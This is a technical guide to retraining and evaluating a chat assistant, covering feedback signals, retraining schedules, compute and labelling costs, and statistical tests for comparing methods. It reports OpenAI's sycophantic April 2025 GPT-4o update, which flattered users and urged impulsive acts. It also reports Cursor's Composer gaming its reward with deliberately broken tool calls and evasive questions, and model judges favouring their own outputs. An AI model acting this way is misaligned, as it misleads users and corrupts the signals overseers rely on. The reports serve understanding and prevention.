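The user's next message could be a richer source of feedback than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a model could estimate the user's sentiment in about 67% of conversations, while 2% had any ratings. However, when Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on feedback from users' follow-up messages in chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, it helped on the short questions in one benchmark but not on the longer, more complex ones in another.

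For the assistant, the safest way to use all these signals is to choose which conversations to inspect. A thumbs-down or an annoyed reply probably indicates a failure, and an annotator can then decide what went wrong and write or choose a better response. This review also limits the harm from users who dislike a correct refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model penalised such refusals.

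### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 passed most of the company's tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined those that helped. The April update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone.

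The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mainly worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

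The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its metrics included thumbs clicks, which were also part of the new reward. A policy that learns to please people in the moment will tend to do well on both the test and the reward. Meta caught V12 in its live test only because V12 made people chat less. A flattering model might have made them chat more, and it would then have looked like a success on both of Meta's measures.

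OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. To reduce the damage, the company changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them to the update.

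OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback before a launch. It made these commitments in the week after the incident, and its account includes no evidence yet of how well they work. For a small team, the most useful change is giving the people who test the model by hand the authority to stop a release, which takes almost no extra resources.

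### How often developers retrain

Frequent retraining predates today's chat products. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Meta also collected new data between its six rounds of training for Llama 3, but those rounds took place before release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has the fastest published schedules.

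Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

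$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor produces a new checkpoint as often as every five hours and releases it only if it passes a set of automatic tests. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no margins of error.

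| Model | Interval between versions | Main source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Composer | As little as 5 hours | Users' responses to edits |
| Anthropic's research models, 2022 | About a week | Human preference labels |
| CharacterFlywheel, after launch | 19 to 41 days | Annotators' preferences, with user signals as a supplement |
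| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About ten weeks on average | Several rewards, including users' clicks in the April 2025 update |

Cursor can update Tab quickly because it gets plenty of feedback that closely reflects what it wants to improve. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion has usually found it useful. The assistant's users might take days to discover that its advice was bad, and most never report it. Updating the assistant every few hours from their clicks would mostly train it on their first impressions.

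Even with good feedback, Composer learned to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make a broken request when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. They argue that such exploits are easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, but the users have to put up with them until someone notices.

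### A retraining policy for the assistant

A team can check for staleness on a calendar and retrain when the checks give it a reason. Once a month, it could sample recent traffic and look at four things:

| Monthly check | What to do if it gets worse |
|---|---|
| Quality of replies to new kinds of prompt or user | Add these prompts to the next training run, and bring it forward if many users are affected |
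| Reward model's agreement with newly labelled pairs | Update the reward model before the next run, but leave the assistant alone |
| Rate of known faults, such as padding or flattery | Try a change to the system prompt, then retrain if it fails |
| Correct math and code answers that the checker rejects | Fix the checker |

An outdated reward model does harm only when someone uses it to train or choose a model. Meta's figures suggest that a team should label new pairs just before each training run, because a reward model from the previous cycle may be little better than guessing. The checkers for code and math don't need to be refreshed, but their prompts do. If the monthly checks show no problem, a small team has little reason to match Meta's interval of three to six weeks, since each release carries risk.

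The next decision is whether to start from the SFT model again or continue from the deployed one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options over four rounds of training. It used a large reward model in place of human annotators so that it could measure how far each policy exploited the smaller reward models it was trained on. Restarting from the SFT model each time was more robust but gave the policy less room to improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover when an early round had gone wrong.

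They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. For example, if a parameter moved from 0.50 to 0.56, the next round might start it at 0.53. This keeps some of the progress and some of the damage. All of these results come from a 410-million-parameter policy, far smaller than a production chat model, so they are only a rough guide. Meta's procedure is consistent with them, since its SFT stage starts from Llama 3.1 70B and earlier versions contribute mainly through their data.

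Restarting is a sensible default for full retraining cycles. Continuing from the deployed model suits a small, urgent fix, such as a short DPO run to stop one type of harmful reply. The team should add the preference pairs from that fix to the next full run, or the fault will come back.

Old preference data is worth keeping. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training the reward model on data from every round gave much better results than the alternatives, including training on only the latest round. For most methods, gains shrank after the third round. Some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. Meta also kept all its batches, and Nie and colleagues credit its stable annotation guidelines for preventing conflicts between old and new labels. If the assistant's guidelines change, for example to allow medical questions it used to refuse, the team should relabel or remove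 the affected pairs.

Old DPO pairs are also worth keeping when each cycle restarts from the SFT model, because the new run has to correct the same faults again. For example, the deployed assistant may no longer open its emails with several lines of pleasantries, but the SFT model still does. Recent prompts matter most in online training, as Meta's A/B test showed. A good division is to use the full history for the reward model and the DPO stage, and mostly recent traffic for the prompts in the online stage.

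Privacy filtering has to come before anyone reads or labels the conversations. Meta uses both rules and models to catch identifying details in its traffic before annotation and training. The assistant's users will also paste in passwords and access keys with their code, and fixed patterns can often catch these. No filter finds everything, so the team should use only conversations that its terms and users' settings allow, and should record which conversation each training example came from. If a user later asks the company to delete their data, the team can remove those examples, and a model retrained from the SFT checkpoint rather than the deployed model will not carry over their influence. For sensitive topics, staff can replace the original prompts with new ones of the same type.

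Before a release, the team should rehearse rolling back to the old version. This requires keeping the previous weights, system prompt and serving settings together, with enough capacity to take all the traffic again. Releasing the new model to a small share of users first, and keeping some users on the old one for a while, makes rollback faster because the old version is still running. The survey of reward models also advises storing the whole reward specification with each version, including judge prompts, rubrics, thresholds and the way scores are combined. Without it, the team could restore the old assistant but might never find out which change made the new one worse.

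## What each method costs to run

Retraining every few months makes training a recurring cost. A team pays for GPU memory to hold the models, response generation, labels and checkers, experiments, and the staff who evaluate and release each version. Offline DPO saves money mainly on generation and experiments. Based on Olmo 3's figures, the DPO run for a 7-billion-parameter chat model costs about $450 in GPU time, and the reinforcement learning run costs about $7,600. Both are small compared with the salaries of the people who prepare and test a release.

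These conversions use $2 per hour for an H100 GPU, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed in their 2025 estimate of Olmo 3's cost. Rental prices change, so a team should substitute the price it pays.

### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

Training with the Adam optimiser usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB to train and 16 GB if frozen. The table's figures apply when the reward model and PPO's value function are the same size as the policy.

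| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy, 128 GB | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy, 128 GB | Reference, 16 GB | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no reference model | Policy, 128 GB | None | 128 GB, plus the generation engine |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy, 128 GB | Reference and reward model, 32 GB | 160 GB, plus the generation engine |
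| PPO with a reward model | Policy and value function, 256 GB | Reference and reward model, 32 GB | 288 GB, plus the generation engine |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so even DPO needs at least two of them. PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO because it also trains a second model, the value function.

The generation engine, the software that produces the rollouts, holds its own 16 GB copy of the policy and a cache of intermediate results for every response in progress. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cache takes about 131 KB per token, so 64 responses of 4,000 tokens need another 34 GB.

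Activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients, take more memory as responses get longer and can limit a run more than the weights do. Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, describes training a small Llama 3.2 model on one machine with eight 40 GB GPUs. For the preference stage, Siri had to cut the maximum length from 24,576 tokens to 8,192 and drop the long examples. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions then fell from 27% to 21%. Siri suspects that losing the long examples skewed the training.

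Long responses probably contributed more to the memory shortage than the extra copy of the model that DPO keeps as a reference, which Siri blames. The copy's weights take only 2 to 6 GB of the machine's 320 GB (the post gives the model's size as both 1 and 3 billion parameters). A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens computes a score for each of them at every position in a response. At 4 bytes per score, a single response of 24,576 tokens takes 12.6 GB. DPO needs these scores for two responses from two models, although some software computes them in smaller pieces. A team that runs out of memory should check how its software handles long responses before removing them from the data.

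**Precomputed reference probabilities.** A team can compute the reference model's probabilities before an offline DPO run and then unload that model, which reduces total memory from 144 GB to 128 GB. For 100,000 pairs, the team stores 200,000 numbers, which take up less than 1 MB.

Storing the reference model's log-probabilities saves time when the team trains on the same pairs repeatedly. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as evaluating the token, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the computation in an ordinary DPO run. In a search over four learning rates and three values of β, the team would evaluate the reference model on each pair once instead of twelve times, saving about 23% of the computation. Online training can't reuse stored values this way because every batch contains new responses.

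**Low-rank adapters.** An adapter keeps the original weights frozen and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Adapters of this rank throughout an 8-billion-parameter model have about 42 million parameters, which take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each.

With adapters, the policy needs 16.7 GB of memory instead of 128 GB. Switching them off restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference without a second copy. DPO then fits in about 17 GB before activations, and GRPO with a reward model in about 33 GB plus the generation engine. But adapters do little to reduce activations and don't shorten rollouts, so they save proportionally less in online training. They also limit how the model can change. A team should compare one adapter run with one full run on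 its own tests before relying on adapters.

### What Olmo 3's training runs used

Most developers publish, at best, one figure for pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for every stage of Olmo 3. The table gives GPU hours for the final runs specific to Instruct and to the long-reasoning Think models.

| Stage | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Think |
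|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 167 | 647 | – | – |
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 286 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 472 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 27,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, generator | 3,305 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 68,500 |
| Total GPU hours | 4,169 | 7,128 | 10,046 | 96,561 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $8,338 | $14,256 | $20,092 | $193,122 |

Both variants also build on an earlier SFT stage with reasoning examples, which took 2,409 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 18,070 for the larger one. A team that starts from a base model and wants the same SFT stage has to add these hours to its total.

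The 7B Instruct column is the closest to the assistant. Reinforcement learning took 91% of that model's GPU hours, cost 17 times as much as DPO, and raised the model's MATH score by about eight points. The reinforcement learning hours in the table match a 59-hour run on the 64 GPUs that Ettinger and colleagues list for it. The run had 450 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, so it trained on about 230,000 responses at 3.3 cents each.

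Training a model for long reasoning takes far more compute and energy. The training stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 13.5 times as many GPU hours as those specific to Instruct, and 17 times as much energy. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and its trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct. If the assistant can answer most requests without a long chain of reasoning, the team avoids most of this extra compute and energy.

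Token counts alone don't predict cost. The 7B Think run processed 13 times as many tokens as 7B Instruct but used only 2.6 times as many GPU hours. Morrison and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of the Instruct run's GPU hours may have gone to waiting for slow responses or to groups discarded because their rewards were identical. If so, another team could do the same training for less.

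**Paying for idle GPUs.** Rollout generation used 87% of the energy in the 32B Think model's own stages but only 71% of the GPU hours, because the trainer GPUs spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses. A waiting GPU draws 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 for one that is generating, but it costs the same to rent. Renting the trainer GPUs for the time they spent waiting, about three quarters of their 27,400 hours, would cost about $41,000.

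Using fewer trainer GPUs would reduce the waste, but the model has to fit in their memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, and the trainer's 64 GPUs have 5,120 GB. Activations for responses of up to 32,768 tokens use much of the rest. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that they divided the model among the GPUs inefficiently.

After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the 32B Think run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. That is about 113,000 GPU hours, or $226,000. Adding this to the 96,561 hours in the table might count some of the same training twice, because the table doesn't specify which run it covers. Its reinforcement learning hours equal 17.8 days on 224 GPUs, which matches neither the 21-day extension nor the original run of about five days.

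### Faster generation and cheaper ways to get fresh responses

Because generating responses takes most of the time, better software can save more than a loss function that takes less compute. In one of the main Olmo 3 runs, a typical step took 1,000 seconds to generate responses and 125 seconds to train on them. Ettinger and colleagues ran the two at the same time, so the length of a step depended only on generation.

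Continuous batching and in-flight updates made generation faster. If a GPU waits for a fixed batch of responses to finish, the places of the short ones stay empty until the longest is done. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000, so this could have wasted up to 54% of the computation. Continuous batching starts a new response as soon as another finishes. In-flight updates load new weights into the generation engine without waiting for unfinished responses, so some responses come partly from an older version of the policy.

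On a two-hour benchmark, the original software generated 881 tokens per second. Continuous batching raised this to 975, better handling of parallel tasks to 1,358, and in-flight updates to 2,949. For the 7-billion-parameter thinking model, one pass through the data first took 14 days on nine eight-GPU machines. With the improved software, it took seven days on five of these machines. At $2 per GPU hour, the cost fell from about $48,000 to $13,000. A team should therefore use a mature training library rather than write its own.

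Iterative DPO offers fresh responses at a much lower price. Suppose that over three rounds the assistant answers 30,000 prompts eight times each, with 500 tokens per reply, for a total of 120 million tokens. At the benchmark's 2,949 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs, generation takes 11 hours, or about 90 GPU hours. The benchmark used older A100 GPUs, but even at the H100 price this costs $180. DPO training would add a few hundred dollars, so although DP3O takes 42% less training time than iterative DPO, it would save little money at this scale.

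This estimate assumes that a reward model scores the replies and that generation and training alternate on the same machines. Because they alternate, the team doesn't have to synchronize two groups of GPUs, which takes much of the engineering effort in online training.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Many runs come before the final one. Morrison and colleagues also counted the GPU hours used to try data mixtures and settings, and those used in failed runs.

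| Stage, all Olmo 3 models | Final runs | Development | Share spent on development | Total at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | $599,000 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | $135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | $1,006,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, generator | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | $1,819,000 |

Development makes up a larger share of total compute for DPO than for any other method because DPO's final runs are so short. Even so, DPO's development took the least compute by far, at about 65,000 GPU hours, a twentieth of the 1.3 million for reinforcement learning. At the 7B Instruct prices, 30 full DPO runs would cost $13,500, and 30 reinforcement learning runs would cost $227,000.

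Reinforcement learning experiments are expensive, so Ettinger and colleagues could not test every combination of datasets and settings. They tried individual datasets for 500 to 1,000 steps on an intermediate checkpoint, tested changes to the algorithm on math alone, and ran the full mixture only occasionally. They then reused the 7-billion-parameter model's data mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model without retuning it. A small team will have to take similar shortcuts, and will be less sure of its reinforcement learning settings than of its DPO settings.

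These proportions seem typical of teams that develop a new recipe. In *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, Lambert writes that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few training runs, and that Tülu 3 took thousands of experiments and evaluations. Olmo 3's development used about 34 times as much computing power as its final runs for DPO, and 11 times as much for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu (2026), based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies.

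A team that adopts a published recipe can spend much less. Working alone on one machine, Siri completed extra pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning within weeks by following the recipe for another small open model. Siri found reinforcement learning the hardest stage to tune. It required careful adjustment of four batch settings to avoid running out of memory, but it roughly doubled accuracy on grade-school math.

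Generating synthetic data also takes a lot of compute, which final-run figures leave out. Olmo 3's developers used 4.9 million GPU hours on a supercomputer to generate training examples and filter prompts. Those GPUs were slower than H100s, so the hours aren't comparable with the ones above. Most teams can avoid this work by starting from the public Olmo 3 datasets and generating new responses only for prompts specific to their product.

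### Labels, judges and checkers

The price of a human preference label depends mostly on how long the annotator takes. If an annotator needs four minutes to read two replies and choose one, and each hour costs the company $45 including management and quality checks, a label costs $3. At that rate, 5,000 labels cost $15,000, which is 33 times the price of the DPO run that would use them. Long answers, specialist subjects or a second opinion on every pair could easily triple the cost of a label. These figures are planning assumptions, and a team should replace them after timing a batch of a few hundred pairs.

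Model judges are much cheaper than human labelers. GPT-4o's judging for Tülu 3 cost about 3.7 cents per prompt. At that rate, judging 20,000 prompts would cost $740, about as much as 250 human labels. Prices have also fallen. Ettinger and colleagues cut the cost of running AlpacaEval by about 90% when they changed its judge from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

Ettinger and colleagues hosted their Qwen3 32B judge themselves, with its reasoning turned off. Its weights take 64 GB, so in practice it needs at least two GPUs to leave room for long conversations. If general chat made up the same share of a run as it did for the Instruct models, the judge would score about 67,000 of 230,000 responses. At one cent per response, a paid service would add $670 to a run that costs $7,600. Running the judge in-house saves little money at this scale, but it prevents a provider from changing or withdrawing the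 judge halfway through a run.

Automatic checkers cost little to run, since comparing two math answers doesn't require a GPU. Test suites are harder to run. Some of Olmo 3's test cases penalise slow programs, and a single test case can use hundreds of megabytes of memory. Ettinger and colleagues ran them on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that starts many small jobs at once, so that slow tests would not hold up training. The larger expense is the staff time needed to write tests, remove bad ones and read correct answers that the checker rejects.

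### Hosted fine-tuning

A hosted service can spare a team most of the work on memory and generation, because the provider runs the training. OpenAI offered hosted training for both DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a program or model that grades each response. It is now closing the platform. OpenAI's guides *Direct preference optimization* and *Reinforcement fine-tuning* both state that new users can no longer join and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months.

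The last day to start new fine-tuning jobs with OpenAI is 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's hosted evaluation platform will become read-only on 31 October 2026 and is due to shut down on 30 November, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

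A team starting now therefore can't plan around this service. A team already using it should move its preference pairs, graders and test sets into files it controls, because they will be just as useful with an open-weight model. Before choosing another host, the team should ask whether it can download the trained weights and whether the price includes rollouts and grader calls. On Olmo 3's figures, a price that covers only the training step would leave out most of the cost of reinforcement learning.

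### Evaluation and release

Evaluation takes a noticeable share of the time even before people get involved. For the 32-billion-parameter thinking model, the SFT stage took 36 hours to try four learning rates in parallel, then about 12 hours to evaluate, merge and confirm the checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that checkpoint evaluation uses a larger share of compute in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

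Unstable clusters also delay training. A full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours of running time but several days to finish because the cluster was unstable. The first 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run lost at least one of its five days to the same problem. The GPU hours for a successful run don't include the time engineers spend restarting it.

Eight person-weeks per release is a reasonable estimate for the assistant. This could include two weeks to sample and filter traffic and supervise the labelling, two to run and monitor training, three to test the candidates by hand and on benchmarks, and one for the live test and rollout. At $5,000 per week including overheads, staff time costs $40,000 per release. By comparison, Olmo 3's final SFT and DPO runs would cost less than $800 for a model of the assistant's size.

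### A year's budget for the assistant

The budget below compares quarterly offline retraining with monthly online training. It also includes quarterly online training, which separates the cost of the method from the cost of the schedule. It rests on these assumptions:

- The assistant has about 8 billion parameters, answers without long reasoning, and needs the same GPU hours as Olmo 3 7B Instruct: 392 for SFT and DPO, or 4,169 with reinforcement learning.
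- The team follows a published recipe and adapts it once a year, using 10 times the hours of a final run, the low end of Lambert's range. Each release then takes three full runs.
- Generating pairs and running benchmarks takes 500 GPU hours per release. Online training brings this to 2,000, because the reward model and judge occupy eight more GPUs during each run.
- Each release uses 5,000 new human labels at $3 and 20,000 newly judged prompts at 3.7 cents.
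- Each release takes eight person-weeks. Online training also needs one full-time engineer, at $250,000 a year, to maintain the generation system and the reward model.

| Annual cost | Quarterly offline | Quarterly online | Monthly online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the recipe | $8,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
| Training runs for releases | $9,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Pairs, benchmarks and scoring models | $4,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
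| Human labels | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Paid model judge | $3,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Staff | $160,000 | $410,000 | $730,000 |
| Total | $244,000 | $672,000 | $1,350,000 |

The budget leaves out the cost of serving the assistant to users, which the team pays with any method. It also assumes the team can rent GPUs as needed. Reserving 64 H100s for the whole year would cost $1.12 million, and monthly training would use them for only about a third of that time.

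Monthly online training costs more than five times as much as quarterly offline retraining, and most of the increase comes from releasing more often. Switching from offline to online training while keeping quarterly releases adds $428,000, of which $250,000 is for the extra engineer. Going from quarterly to monthly releases adds another $678,000, which a team that wants online training can save by staying on a quarterly schedule.

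Mistakes in these three assumptions would change the monthly online budget more than the quarterly offline budget. If GPUs cost $4 per hour, the offline budget rises by $21,000 and the online budget by $432,000. If annotators need 12 minutes per pair instead of four, the increases are $120,000 offline and $360,000 online. If the team has to develop its own recipe at 100 times the cost of a final run, the increases are $71,000 offline and $750,000 online.

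Iterative DPO on the quarterly schedule would cost a little more than the offline plan. Generating replies for the year's runs would add about $4,000, and training and checking a reward model might take two more person-weeks per release, or $40,000 a year. Even with several thousand dollars for the additional training, the total would stay below $300,000.

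## Testing whether the next method is worth adopting

Published comparisons can suggest which method to try next, but their models, prompts and judges differ from any one team's. A team can determine whether a method is worth adopting for its own product by changing one thing at a time, comparing the result with a well-tuned version of its current method, and fixing the budget for both in advance.

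If the assistant's team switches from DPO to GRPO, adds 20,000 prompts and replaces the reward model in the same run, a better score won't show which change to keep. But changes that help separately can do harm together, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update, so the team also has to test the combined model before release.

### A tuned baseline and a fixed budget

A new method can look good because the old one had poor settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models using DPO with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The gap between the best and worst settings was 295 points, and the worst settings left the model rated below the SFT model. A team whose baseline used those settings could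 credit a new method with a gain it would have got by changing DPO's learning rate and β.

Settings also transferred badly between datasets. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of nine settings on Olmo 3's preference data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. On the Olmo 3 data, the best β at every model size was 0.01, the lowest value tested, so a search should extend well below the common starting point of 0.1. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed, so some of these rankings may be partly due to chance.

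Validation loss is a poor way to choose settings. The setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, only about halfway between the best and worst settings. Rankings after 30% of training were more useful, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings. The assistant's team could start 12 settings, stop them all at 30% and finish the best three. At $450 per full DPO run, this would cost about $2,600, compared with $5,400 for finishing all 12, not counting evaluation.

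The new method has to beat what the old one could do with the same amount of money, not the same number of runs. For $25,000, the team could buy either three reinforcement learning runs or ten DPO runs and about 6,800 human labels.

When a team picks the best of many runs, the winning score tends to exaggerate that run's quality. If 17 models are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.6 points above the average. The team should choose a model on one set of prompts and confirm the result on another, unused set.

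### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people compare replies from the new and old models, and *p* is the new model's true win rate. A test at 5% significance has a 5% chance of finding a difference when *p* is 50%. Power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of independent comparisons required is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2} = \frac{1.96}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

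| True win rate | Comparisons | Cost at $3 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 195 | $585 |
| 55% | 780 | $2,340 |
| 53% | 2,180 | $6,540 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $14,700 |

Detecting a 52% win rate would use nearly all of the 5,000 labels budgeted for a release. The team should therefore decide before testing how large a gain would justify adopting the method.

With 780 comparisons, the new model has to win at least 418 for the result to be significant. Falling short doesn't prove that the models are equal. If it wins 400, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 47.8% to 54.8%, so the true rate could still be 53%.

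Comparisons count as independent only if they come from different prompts, and preferably different users. Ten labels on one pair are much less informative than one label on each of ten pairs. The team also has to collect the planned number of comparisons, since stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate well above 5%.

For math and code, both models can attempt the same problems, and the comparison depends only on the problems that exactly one of them solves. If those make up 10% of the set, detecting a two-point gain takes about 2,000 problems. With 500 problems, only gains of about four points or more can be detected reliably.

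### Why one training run can mislead

These sample sizes are for comparing two finished models. Repeating the training with a different random seed would produce a different model, so a win for one GRPO checkpoint doesn't establish that GRPO is the better method. This hardly matters for a single release, because the team ships the better model even if it won by luck. But a team that wants to use a method in every future cycle needs to know how it performs on average across training runs.

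Some of the variation comes from evaluation. Lambert's RLHF Book gives standard deviations from repeated evaluations of 14 models during the development of Olmo 3: 1.48 points on GPQA (hard science questions), 1.24 on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. If each model is evaluated once, a difference between two models has to exceed about 3.4 points on AlpacaEval, but only 0.7 on MATH, to stand out from this noise. Averaging ten evaluations would reduce AlpacaEval's standard deviation to about 0.4. Scores vary most on small test sets. In *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, nearly 90% of results varied by less than a point between runs, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on a benchmark with 100 questions.

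Repeating the evaluation can't remove variation between training runs, which is often larger. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds. Most standard deviations were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9, on code. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and *d* is the true gain, the number of runs required for each method is about

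$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

With σ at 2 points, detecting a four-point gain takes about four runs of each method, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 16. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when there are this few. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a more discouraging example, a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected the results more than any change to the data or recipe did. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each version, and detecting a 3.2-point effect about 40.

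Training reward doesn't show whether a seed was unlucky. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows two reinforcement learning runs with nearly identical training rewards, one of which did far worse on validation problems. Both started from a very early pretraining checkpoint, so the gap may be smaller in a finished chat model.

Seed variation also weakens a result that favours plain DPO. Li found no significant improvement from 19 alternative losses and states that five runs of each were enough to detect a one-point gain. But plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across runs, so detecting a gain that small would take about 80 runs of each. One alternative, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher and still missed the strict significance threshold Li set to account for the 19 comparisons. A strict threshold was sensible, because testing 19 useless changes at the 5% level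 would produce at least one false success about 62% of the time. Given these results, most of the losses are unlikely to beat plain DPO by a large margin, but the study can't rule out gains of a few points.

Three seeds are a practical minimum for deciding whether to adopt a method. With three seeds and a σ of 2 points, the averages have to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be significant. Three DPO runs cost about $1,350 and three reinforcement learning runs about $22,800, so the team can afford enough runs to detect small gains in DPO but only large ones in reinforcement learning.

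### What model judges get wrong

In total, 4,900 verdicts from a model judge cost about $180 at 3.7 cents each. That makes small differences cheap to detect, but more verdicts don't reduce a judge's bias. If the judge overrates long replies, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate that still includes that bias.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length with a regression. It predicts the judge's choice from the difference between the two models, the difference in length between their replies, and the difficulty of the prompt. It then calculates the win rate the model would have if the replies were equally long. Leaving out difficulty, the prediction is

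$$P(\text{new reply wins}) = \sigma(a + b\,\ell)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, *a* is the new model's advantage at equal length, ℓ is the scaled difference in length and *b* is the effect of length on the judge. If *a* is 0.2 and the new model's longer replies add 0.4, the raw win rate is about 65%, but the length-controlled rate is 55%.

Across 38 models, this correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's vote-based ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The method treats the whole effect of length as bias, so it can penalise a model whose longer replies include details users wanted. It doesn't correct for headings, lists or a confident tone. A team could add similar corrections for features it can count, and should at least report how often each model uses them.

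Judges don't all share the same biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in Skywork, one of the four judges it examined. A judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences, so choosing the judge with the highest agreement isn't enough.

Many judges also favour replies from their own model family. This is hard to measure because the favoured replies may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own replies with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give their own families higher scores. Some judges did not favour their own replies, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than their quality warranted.

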